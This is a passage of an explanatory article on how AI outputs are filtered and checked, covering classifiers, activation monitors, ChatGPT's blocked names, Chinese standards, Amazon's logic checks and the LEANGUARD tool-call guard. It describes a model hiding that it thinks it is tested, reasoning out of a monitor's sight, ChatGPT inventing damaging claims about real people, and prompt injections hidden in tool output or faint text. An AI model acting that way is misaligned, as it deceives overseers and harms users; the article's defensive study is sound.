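At launch, Fable 5's biology filter blocked almost every biology question and sent it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution to permit more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which reduced these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful content but doesn't report how often it fails to. Users have no way to check whether the filter now misses more, although they could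 measure the drop in diversions themselves.

### Monitors that read internal activity

The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ turns the model's internal activity into a score, but newer tools can describe such activity in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together, one to describe an internal vector in words and the other to rebuild the vector from that description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without saying so in its replies.

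Such tools could help with outputs that look harmless, since they don't depend on the wording of the reply. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for an ordinary monitor to read. The update argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly.

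Training a model to turn internal activity into sentences rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the vector, but does not directly reward true ones. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says more broadly that the "efficacy and limits" of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

### The names ChatGPT would not print

Less is publicly known about explicit rules, partly because companies seldom publish their lists. Copilot's filter for copied code is one of the few that outsiders have tested. Another rule became public by accident in late November 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". It would begin a reply, stop at the name and show an error message. Within days, users had found several more such names, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American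 law professor.

OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and soon removed the block. It did not explain in detail why the other names were blocked, but ChatGPT had earlier invented damaging claims about both Hood and Turley, and Hood had threatened to sue. The blocks did not apply when developers used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface, which suggests a separate filter was responsible.

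The rule guaranteed that ChatGPT could not repeat a false story about Brian Hood under that name, whatever the model had learned. But it also stopped ChatGPT from writing anything true about him by name, or about anyone else called Brian Hood, and a description such as "the mayor who threatened to sue" could still identify him. The rule also created a new weakness, because anyone could put a blocked name into a document in print too faint for people to notice, and ChatGPT might break off while discussing it.

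The public found and mapped this fault within days because the filter gave the same result every time. OpenAI could fix each error by deleting one entry, without changing the verdict on any other name. By contrast, Anthropic had to train a new classifier to correct Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, and this changed the verdicts on unrelated coding requests.

### What regulators ask for

Western laws mostly specify a result or a process and leave the choice of filter to the company. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial tests and document them. California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Neither law sets a maximum error rate for an output filter.

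China's rules are far more specific. TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, sets out basic security requirements for generative AI services. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks and covers both sorts of filter:

| Item | Requirement in the 2024 document |
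|---|---|
| Keyword library | at least 10,000 keywords covering 17 of the risks |
| Keywords per risk | at least 200 for each of eight political and security risks, and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination |
| Classifiers | must cover all 31 risks |
| Generated content | at least 90% acceptable on 1,000 test questions, checked separately by people, keywords and classifiers |
| Questions the model should refuse | at least 95% refused, in a sample of 300 |
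| Questions the model should answer | at most 5% refused, in a sample of 300 |

An inspector can count keywords in seconds but learns little from the count about how many wordings the list misses. The minimums for individual risks add up to only 2,500, so a company could reach 10,000 by adding thousands of variants of a few phrases. The document calls for classifiers that cover every risk but sets no minimum accuracy.

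The tests of the whole service are more informative but small. A model that refuses 95% of 300 forbidden questions could have a true rate as low as 92%. By the 3/n rule, a perfect score on 1,000 questions would show only that the failure rate on similar questions is probably below 0.3%. The 5% limit on wrongful refusals is a hundred times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final system refused, but the Chinese test uses questions on sensitive subjects, where mistakes are more likely than in ordinary conversation.

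## Designs that combine rules, proofs and learned classifiers

The refund shop can run a rule and a classifier on the same reply. How it combines the two verdicts determines whether the rule's guarantee still holds.

### Both must approve, or either may

Let R be the set of outputs that the rule passes and C the set that the classifier passes. If both filters must approve an output, the system releases only R ∩ C. Every output in this set is also in R, so anything proved about every output in R still holds, however bad the classifier is. If one approval is enough, the system releases R ∪ C, which includes whatever the classifier passes by mistake, so the proof no longer covers every released output.

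Requiring approval from both the rule and the classifier produces more false positives than accepting approval from either. If the rule wrongly blocks 1% of good replies and the classifier wrongly blocks 2%, requiring both approvals blocks between 2% and 3%, depending on how much the errors overlap. Accepting either approval blocks at most 1%.

Suppose the shop uses a rule to compare the amount with the eligibility record, and sends the note to a classifier:

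| Authorised | Paid | Note | Rule | Classifier | Both must approve | Either may approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | $45 | "Your $45 refund is on its way." | passes | passes | sent | sent |
| $45 | $200 | "Your $45 refund is on its way." | blocks | passes | blocked | sent |
| nothing | $0 | "Every penny you paid is on its way home." | passes | blocks | blocked | sent |
| nothing | $0 | "You will get all your money back." | passes | passes by mistake | sent | sent |

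If the rule and the classifier must both approve, the shop never pays a wrong amount, but a false promise in the note gets through whenever the classifier misses it. If approval from either one is enough, the combination is worse than the rule or the classifier alone, because each approves mistakes that only the other can detect.

Few designers would choose the second arrangement deliberately, but it can arise by accident if a retry path skips the rule or a language model polishes the reply after it has passed the rule. BloomScrub avoids this by repeating its exact-match check after every rewrite. *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) argues that a system can use learned parts freely and still give a guarantee if a sound verifier makes the final check. If a learned judge makes that check, soundness is only probabilistic.

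A rule that checks every output of a learned model may check only the output's form. *Forethought* (2026) describes a system that builds programs from small language models and ordinary code, and the code checks everything the models produce. The paper calls this "contract checking plus empirical validation, not end-to-end formal correctness". Code can confirm that a model returned one of the permitted labels, but usually not that the label was right.

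### A model that chooses among approved replies

A shop can use a learned model to read each customer's message and pick one of twenty approved replies, without letting the model write its own. A person can check all twenty replies, and each choice conveys at most about 4.3 bits. The model may still choose a bad reply for a given message.

A clinical trial of Woebot, a mental health app, gives some idea of how often such a system misunderstands people. Woebot's chatbot leads users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The rules-based version classifies the problem a user describes, asks whether it has understood correctly, and then follows a script. Woebot Health, which makes the app, had argued that rules-based systems reproduced good clinical practice more reliably.

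Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, compared this version with one in which a language model wrote the replies. They randomly assigned 160 American adults to use one or the other for two weeks:

| Measure | Rules-based | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 79 | 81 |
| Problems the app described correctly, according to the user | 178 of 258 (69%) | 286 of 292 (98%) |
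| Average satisfaction score | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Average score for bond with the app, at the end | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Generated replies that broke a safety rule | – | 0 of 2,207 |

The rules-based version misinterpreted about three problems in ten, yet its users were about as satisfied as those with the generative version. The confirmation question may explain this, since it let users correct the app. According to Woebot Health, most people in both groups thought they had the generative version.

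In the generative version, classifiers screened users' messages for signs of danger and for irrelevant requests. A commercial content filter, a format check and a list of banned words screened the model's replies. After the trial, two staff members read every generated reply and found no medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language or off-topic answers. One reply counted as a pass because it broke none of the rules, although it told a user who mentioned being hungover that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

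Woebot Health, the vendor, funded the trial and employed all its authors. The trial was too small to test for differences between the groups, and it excluded people with a recent suicide attempt or a current suicide plan, who would have been the hardest test of the filters. The language model dates from 2022, so a current one would probably do better both at writing and at choosing among scripts.

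The refund shop can prevent the most expensive wrong choices by attaching a condition to each approved reply. For example, "We will refund your order in full" is available only when the authorised amount equals the order total. Ordinary code removes the replies whose conditions fail, and the model chooses from the rest. A bad choice may be unhelpful, but it can't promise money that the shop hasn't authorised. The guarantee now depends on the order record being right, and customers with unusual questions still need a person.

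### Converting content before checking it

A list of approved replies can't cover formatted documents, images or long answers. Gateways between computer networks with different levels of trust have to handle such content. One approach is to convert it to a simple format and verify the result.

Software that reads a complex format such as PDF is large and often has flaws that an attacker can exploit. In this design, a converter reads the complex file and writes a much simpler one, which a small, separate program checks. Security standards for such transfers call for fully enumerated formats, with limits on properties such as file size, field length and permitted characters. Nobody has to trust the converter, because even an attacker who controls it can send only what the checker accepts.

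*Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against treating a gateway as a single appliance that eliminates risk. The approach it describes covers whole data flows and is used mainly in defence and intelligence. It is meant for organisations that expect targeted attacks through flaws the software's makers don't know about.

Suppose the shop's assistant writes its replies as web pages. A web page can contain invisible text, or a link that displays the shop's address but leads somewhere else. The shop could convert each page to plain text of at most 200 basic keyboard characters. A few lines of code can check that format, and a proof that the code is correct would be short. The conversion would remove pictures, tables and the accents in names such as Zoë.

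Conversion can also change the meaning. If the assistant crosses out an old amount and writes the new one beside it, the customer should see "Your refund is ~~$200~~ $45". A converter that drops the formatting produces "Your refund is $200 $45". The shop's classifier has to read the converted text because that is what the customer receives.

The checker's proof covers only the format, and "Every penny you paid is on its way home" is valid plain text. Government rules deal with meaning in other ways. Australia's *Data transfers* (2026) requires a trusted person or service to review, authorise and digitally sign anything that leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. When staff export the data by hand, they must also validate the signature, search all text for keywords and quarantine anything that fails until someone has reviewed it. The guidance sets no maximum error rate for the reviewers or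 the keyword search. If the shop used human review, reading ten thousand replies a day at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours.

### Translating replies into logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks try to verify what a reply claims. An, Bayless and colleagues describe the service in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, first released in November 2025. It translates both the company's policy and the chatbot's answer into logic, and a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, compares them:

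1. Language models translate the policy document into a set of formal rules, M. Experts can inspect, test and correct these rules before anyone uses them.
2. Three language models separately translate each question and answer into a premise P and a conclusion C. "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" has the premise that the visitor's funds are at least 50 and the conclusion that the park will admit them.
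3. The solver compares the three translations. By default, the service continues only if all three agree.
4. The solver looks for a case in which M and P are true and C is false. If there is none, C follows from the policy and the service marks the answer as valid. If M and P rule C out, the answer is invalid. Otherwise, the answer could be true or false depending on facts that nobody has stated.

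The solver can find cases that a person or a language model would miss. In one example, a pensioner with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park in low season. The normal senior discount brings the price to $35.75, so a chatbot answers that it isn't. The solver found that buying $15 of credit for $9, which the policy allows, lowers the total to about $35.34, even though using credit reduces the senior discount. Two Claude models had judged the chatbot's wrong answer correct.

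Amazon tested the service on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, three times each. About two-thirds of the answers were valid. The researchers had made most of the others by altering valid ones, for example by removing a necessary condition. Nobody had corrected the translated policies by hand:

| Method | Valid answers approved | Other answers wrongly approved | Approvals that were wrong |
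|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 32.4% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 55.0% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| LINC, an academic system that also uses logic | 6.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

Amazon's headline claim is "soundness" above 99%, but it defines soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrongful approvals. The service wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives 99.4%. A filter that never approved anything would score 100%. A shop would probably care more about the share of approvals that were wrong, shown in the last column, which was one in 18 for the service and one in 13 for the three judges. The service also failed to approve 85% of the valid answers.

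An and colleagues defend this trade-off because a chatbot can revise an answer or pass the customer to a person. On policies from six businesses, which people had helped to correct, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The service itself checked those answers, so some of the newly approved ones may be wrong. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds. Amazon's altered test set is not public, so outsiders can't repeat the main comparison exactly.

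In a small case study of Ryanair's refund rules, experts spent several hours correcting the policy by hand. The service then approved 20 of 44 valid answers, up from 11, and wrongful approvals fell from 2 in 18 to none. With so few cases, the true rate of wrongful approvals could still be as high as 15%. The experts had also seen about two-thirds of the test questions while making their corrections.

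Outside Amazon, *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) applies a similar method to AI-written radiology reports. A solver checks whether each diagnosis follows from the findings listed in the same report, but it can't check whether those findings match the scan. The paper reports better precision with a modest loss of recall.

### A valid proof about the wrong formula

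The solver's answer is exact, but it concerns a formula that a language model wrote. Suppose the shop's policy contains this sentence: "We refund an order only if the customer returns it within 30 days." The correct translation is

refund → days ≤ 30,

where the arrow means "implies". Every refunded order came back within 30 days, but an order that came back in time may still fail some other condition, such as being undamaged. A careless translator might reverse the arrow:

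days ≤ 30 → refund.

The solver then gives these verdicts:

| Reply to the customer | Correct formula | Reversed formula |
|---|---|---|
| "You returned it after 12 days, so you will get a refund." | undetermined | valid |
| "You returned it after 45 days, so you will get a refund." | invalid | undetermined |
| "You returned it after 45 days, so you won't get a refund." | valid | undetermined |

With the reversed formula, a customer who returns a smashed vase after 12 days is promised a refund, and the shop has a valid proof that the promise follows from its rules. The three translations of the reply don't reveal the mistake, because all three are correct and the mistake is in the policy.

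Amazon's case study included an error that the solver did expose. Ryanair's policy begins by refusing refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions later. The automatic translation didn't link the exceptions to the initial rule, so it produced two conflicting rules, one refusing a refund to a passenger denied boarding and the other granting it. The solver reported that the passenger's situation was impossible, which led the experts to the faulty rules. The reversed arrow in the shop's policy doesn't contradict anything, so it wouldn't trigger a report like this.

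Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, study wrong formulas that get the same verdict as the right one. In their simplest example, ">" is replaced with "<", and the solver finds that both versions can be satisfied. Any score that depends only on the verdict must rate such formulas equally and can do no better than chance at telling them apart, so a test has to compare the formula with the original sentence.

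The researchers, some of whom work at Amazon, trained a language model with 27 billion parameters to do this. Given a correct translation and a wrong one that gets the same verdict, the model scored the correct one higher 96% of the time on 950 translations, but only 64% of the time on problems from LogicNLI, a different collection. Guessing would be right half the time. The model also learned to match a reference formula, which may itself misread the sentence. On a set of disputed cases, it predicted agreement with the reference well (0.907, where 0.5 is chance), but it was much worse at predicting agreement with a language-model panel's reading of the sentence (0.679). A learned check like this can reduce translation errors, but the whole system then has an error rate instead of a guarantee.

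*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a way to check a translation by reversing it. A language model turns a legal rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then determines whether the two formulas are equivalent. Across 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, the formulas matched for between 45% and 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law. Finding and repairing the faulty step raised these figures to between 78% and 86%, and using a different model to find the fault raised them further in two cases.

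Agreement still doesn't prove that the translation is right. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the second formula will match the first. An automatic comparison of the English texts suggested that about 16% of the agreeing rules had changed in meaning, though this comparison also makes mistakes, especially with legal language. Like refund policies, the rules that repair didn't fix contained exceptions, nested conditions, and limits that depend on another quantity.

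A person who reads both the policy and the formula can catch the reversed arrow. This check is practical for a page of refund rules, since the shop needs it only once per version of the policy. Replies are harder to check this way, because the shop sends ten thousand a day and a language model has to translate each one.

### Policies on what an agent may do

Translation is much less of a problem when the output is already structured. An agent acts through tool calls, which send other software requests with named fields, such as "refund order 1182, $45, to the original card". A rule can compare those fields with the order record without interpreting any prose.

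Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe several systems that apply explicit policies to tool calls. CaMeL keeps the trusted instructions that direct the agent apart from untrusted data, and restricts where information may go. Progent limits each agent to the tools and arguments its task needs. LEANGUARD, which is unrelated to the guard model of the same name that Na tested, adds a machine-checked proof. It intercepts each call and allows it only if all of the following are true:

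- at least one rule permits this type of call;
- the call meets every requirement that applies to it;
- no prohibition applies;
- every check runs without an error.

The last condition prevents a common mistake. A policy might permit refunds to customers who are *not* flagged for fraud. If a customer's flag is missing from the database, a carelessly written program might treat "missing" as "not flagged" and issue the refund, whereas LEANGUARD denies the call.

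Policies can also refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. LEANGUARD records each approved call before carrying it out, so an agent that gets no reply from the payment service can't simply pay again. It takes its facts only from the database, not from the agent's conversation. In one example, a tool's output contains hidden instructions to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card and a false claim that the customer has agreed. LEANGUARD blocks the call because the card isn't on the account and there is no record of the customer's confirmation.

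The Lean theorem establishes that the program allows a call only if the call satisfies the policy's formal definition. Schneider's security automaton for refunds would give the same kind of assurance, but LEANGUARD's rules can use much more information about the order and the customer.

Sankar and colleagues tested their own system with five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters. One benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company. The other, DTap, contains both attacks and harmless tasks. When LEANGUARD denied a call, it told the agent which rule the call had broken:

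| Measure | No guard | LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls carried out | at least 33 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: successful attacks in the user's own request | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: successful attacks hidden in other data | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The zero is expected from the theorem, so the other rows are more informative. The small drop in task completion on τ²-bench could be due to chance. Completion fell more clearly, to 68.9%, when LEANGUARD denied calls without giving a reason.

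The heavy loss on DTap came from the policy, which let agents read records but not change anything, so any task that required a booking or a payment failed. In the telecoms tasks, which rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A policy that permitted legitimate changes would allow more harmless tasks and probably more attacks too, so the fall in attacks on DTap can't be separated from the loss of completed tasks.

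LEANGUARD doesn't check what the agent writes to the customer, so in the refund shop it could stop every unauthorised payment but not stop the assistant from promising one. Attacks that cause harm through the text of a reply still succeeded in 30.2% of the customer-service and travel cases, compared with 41.0% without the guard.

The proof also assumes that the policy is right. A language model drafted the τ²-bench rules from the written policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The resulting 45 rules take up 583 lines of Lean, which a specialist can review in full. The record of the customer's consent is another weak point, because the separate language model that simulated the confirmation screen in the experiments sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

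Reading such policies is difficult even for professionals. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explain the rules controlling access to cloud systems fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. Their tool works out exactly which requests a policy allows and asks a language model for a simpler description. It then counts how many requests each description covers and shows the exact one if the simpler one isn't close enough. When people used the tool to review policy changes, their accuracy on the hardest part of the task rose from 39% to 93%. The shop's manager could use a similar tool to see what an edited refund policy newly allows.

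When LEANGUARD denies a call, it can sometimes suggest a permitted one. For 88 of 252 calls that it had blocked because of a wrong value, Lean found an alternative and proved that it was permitted, usually in about two milliseconds. Most of these alternatives sent the refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran this search only after the experiment, so agents haven't yet had the chance to use the suggestions.

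### Filters that a model writes

People wrote or corrected the rules in all the designs so far. Palla, a system from Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, has a language model write them instead. It relies on the observation that a given model tends to repeat a small number of mistakes:

1. The model under study produces between 50 and 500 outputs.
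2. An existing checker, such as a compiler, separates the good outputs from the bad and sorts the bad ones by type of error.
3. A second model, GPT-5.4 mini, reads examples and writes short Python functions to recognise each type.
4. Palla keeps a function if it catches bad outputs and wrongly triggers on no more than about 1% of known good ones. Otherwise it explains the problem and asks for another attempt.

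The functions then run while the model generates text. If one of them triggers, the system discards the output, blocks the model from beginning with the same text again, and restarts.

One test involved summarising conversations between employees and a personnel department without revealing names or contact details. Palla learned a filter that looks for "named", "called", "identified as" or "referred to as", followed by a capitalised word. Anyone who can read the pattern can predict its mistakes. It would block "a service called Express Delivery" and miss "a man called O'Brien", because the pattern requires a lower-case letter after the capital. The shop could fix either error by editing one line.

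Palla's filters are blocklists written by a model and tested on a sample, with no proof beyond what a reader can see in the code. Kim and colleagues deliberately allow a filter to be wrong in principle if it is right about what a particular model writes. One filter, for example, rejects any program that starts with whitespace. This works for a small Qwen model because its programs that start that way nearly always failed. But the filter rejected valid programs from Google's Gemma, which often begins them with a blank line. A team that switches to a new model would therefore have to learn its filters again.

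The results vary a lot with the task and the model. These are the researchers' own figures:

| Task and model | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in MLIR, a compiler language, that compile (Qwen, 14 billion parameters) | 27.5% | 71.0% |
| Database queries that run (Qwen, 1.5 billion) | 25.2% | 37.8% |
| Database queries that run (Qwen, 7 billion) | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Tokens per TypeScript program (Qwen, 1.5 billion) | 46 | 467 |
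| Tokens per TypeScript program (Llama, 8 billion) | 168 | 839 |

For MLIR, the filters did much better than a grammar, because the grammar allowed common mistakes such as using operations that don't exist. Filtering uses extra tokens because some attempts are abandoned. Summaries needed fewer extra tokens, 27% on average, and kept as much permitted information as before. For four of the models, the filters recognised between 83% and 95% of the summaries that leaked personal data. They recognised only 56% of Gemma's, but Gemma leaked so rarely that Palla had few examples to learn from. This will be a common problem with stronger models, whose errors are rarer and less alike.

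A valid program can still be incorrect. With filters, the smallest Qwen model solved 29 of 50 TypeScript problems, up from 13 or 16 (the paper gives both figures). The other models solved at most two more problems with filters than without, even where far more of their programs compiled.

For database queries, only the smallest model improved by more than chance could explain. Llama often queried a column called "status", which didn't exist, although "statusId" did. A filter that triggered on "status" would have blocked valid queries while the model was still writing "statusId", so Palla discarded it. Kim and colleagues treat this as a limit of filters that act on unfinished text. A filter that waited for the next character, as Frost's streaming filter does, could distinguish the two names.

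*SCOPE* (2026) uses a similar loop to turn written policies into programs. After each round, a language model receives the cases the program got wrong and those it got right, with instructions not to make any fix that would change a correct verdict. Like Palla's 1% test, this safeguard covers only the cases in the sample.

The shop could try this method on its notes, using false promises confirmed by staff as the bad examples. The resulting patterns would quickly and predictably catch the assistant's most common wordings for such promises, but the classifier would still have to check the notes they let through. Each new pattern would also block some honest notes, so the manager should look at what it has blocked before keeping it.
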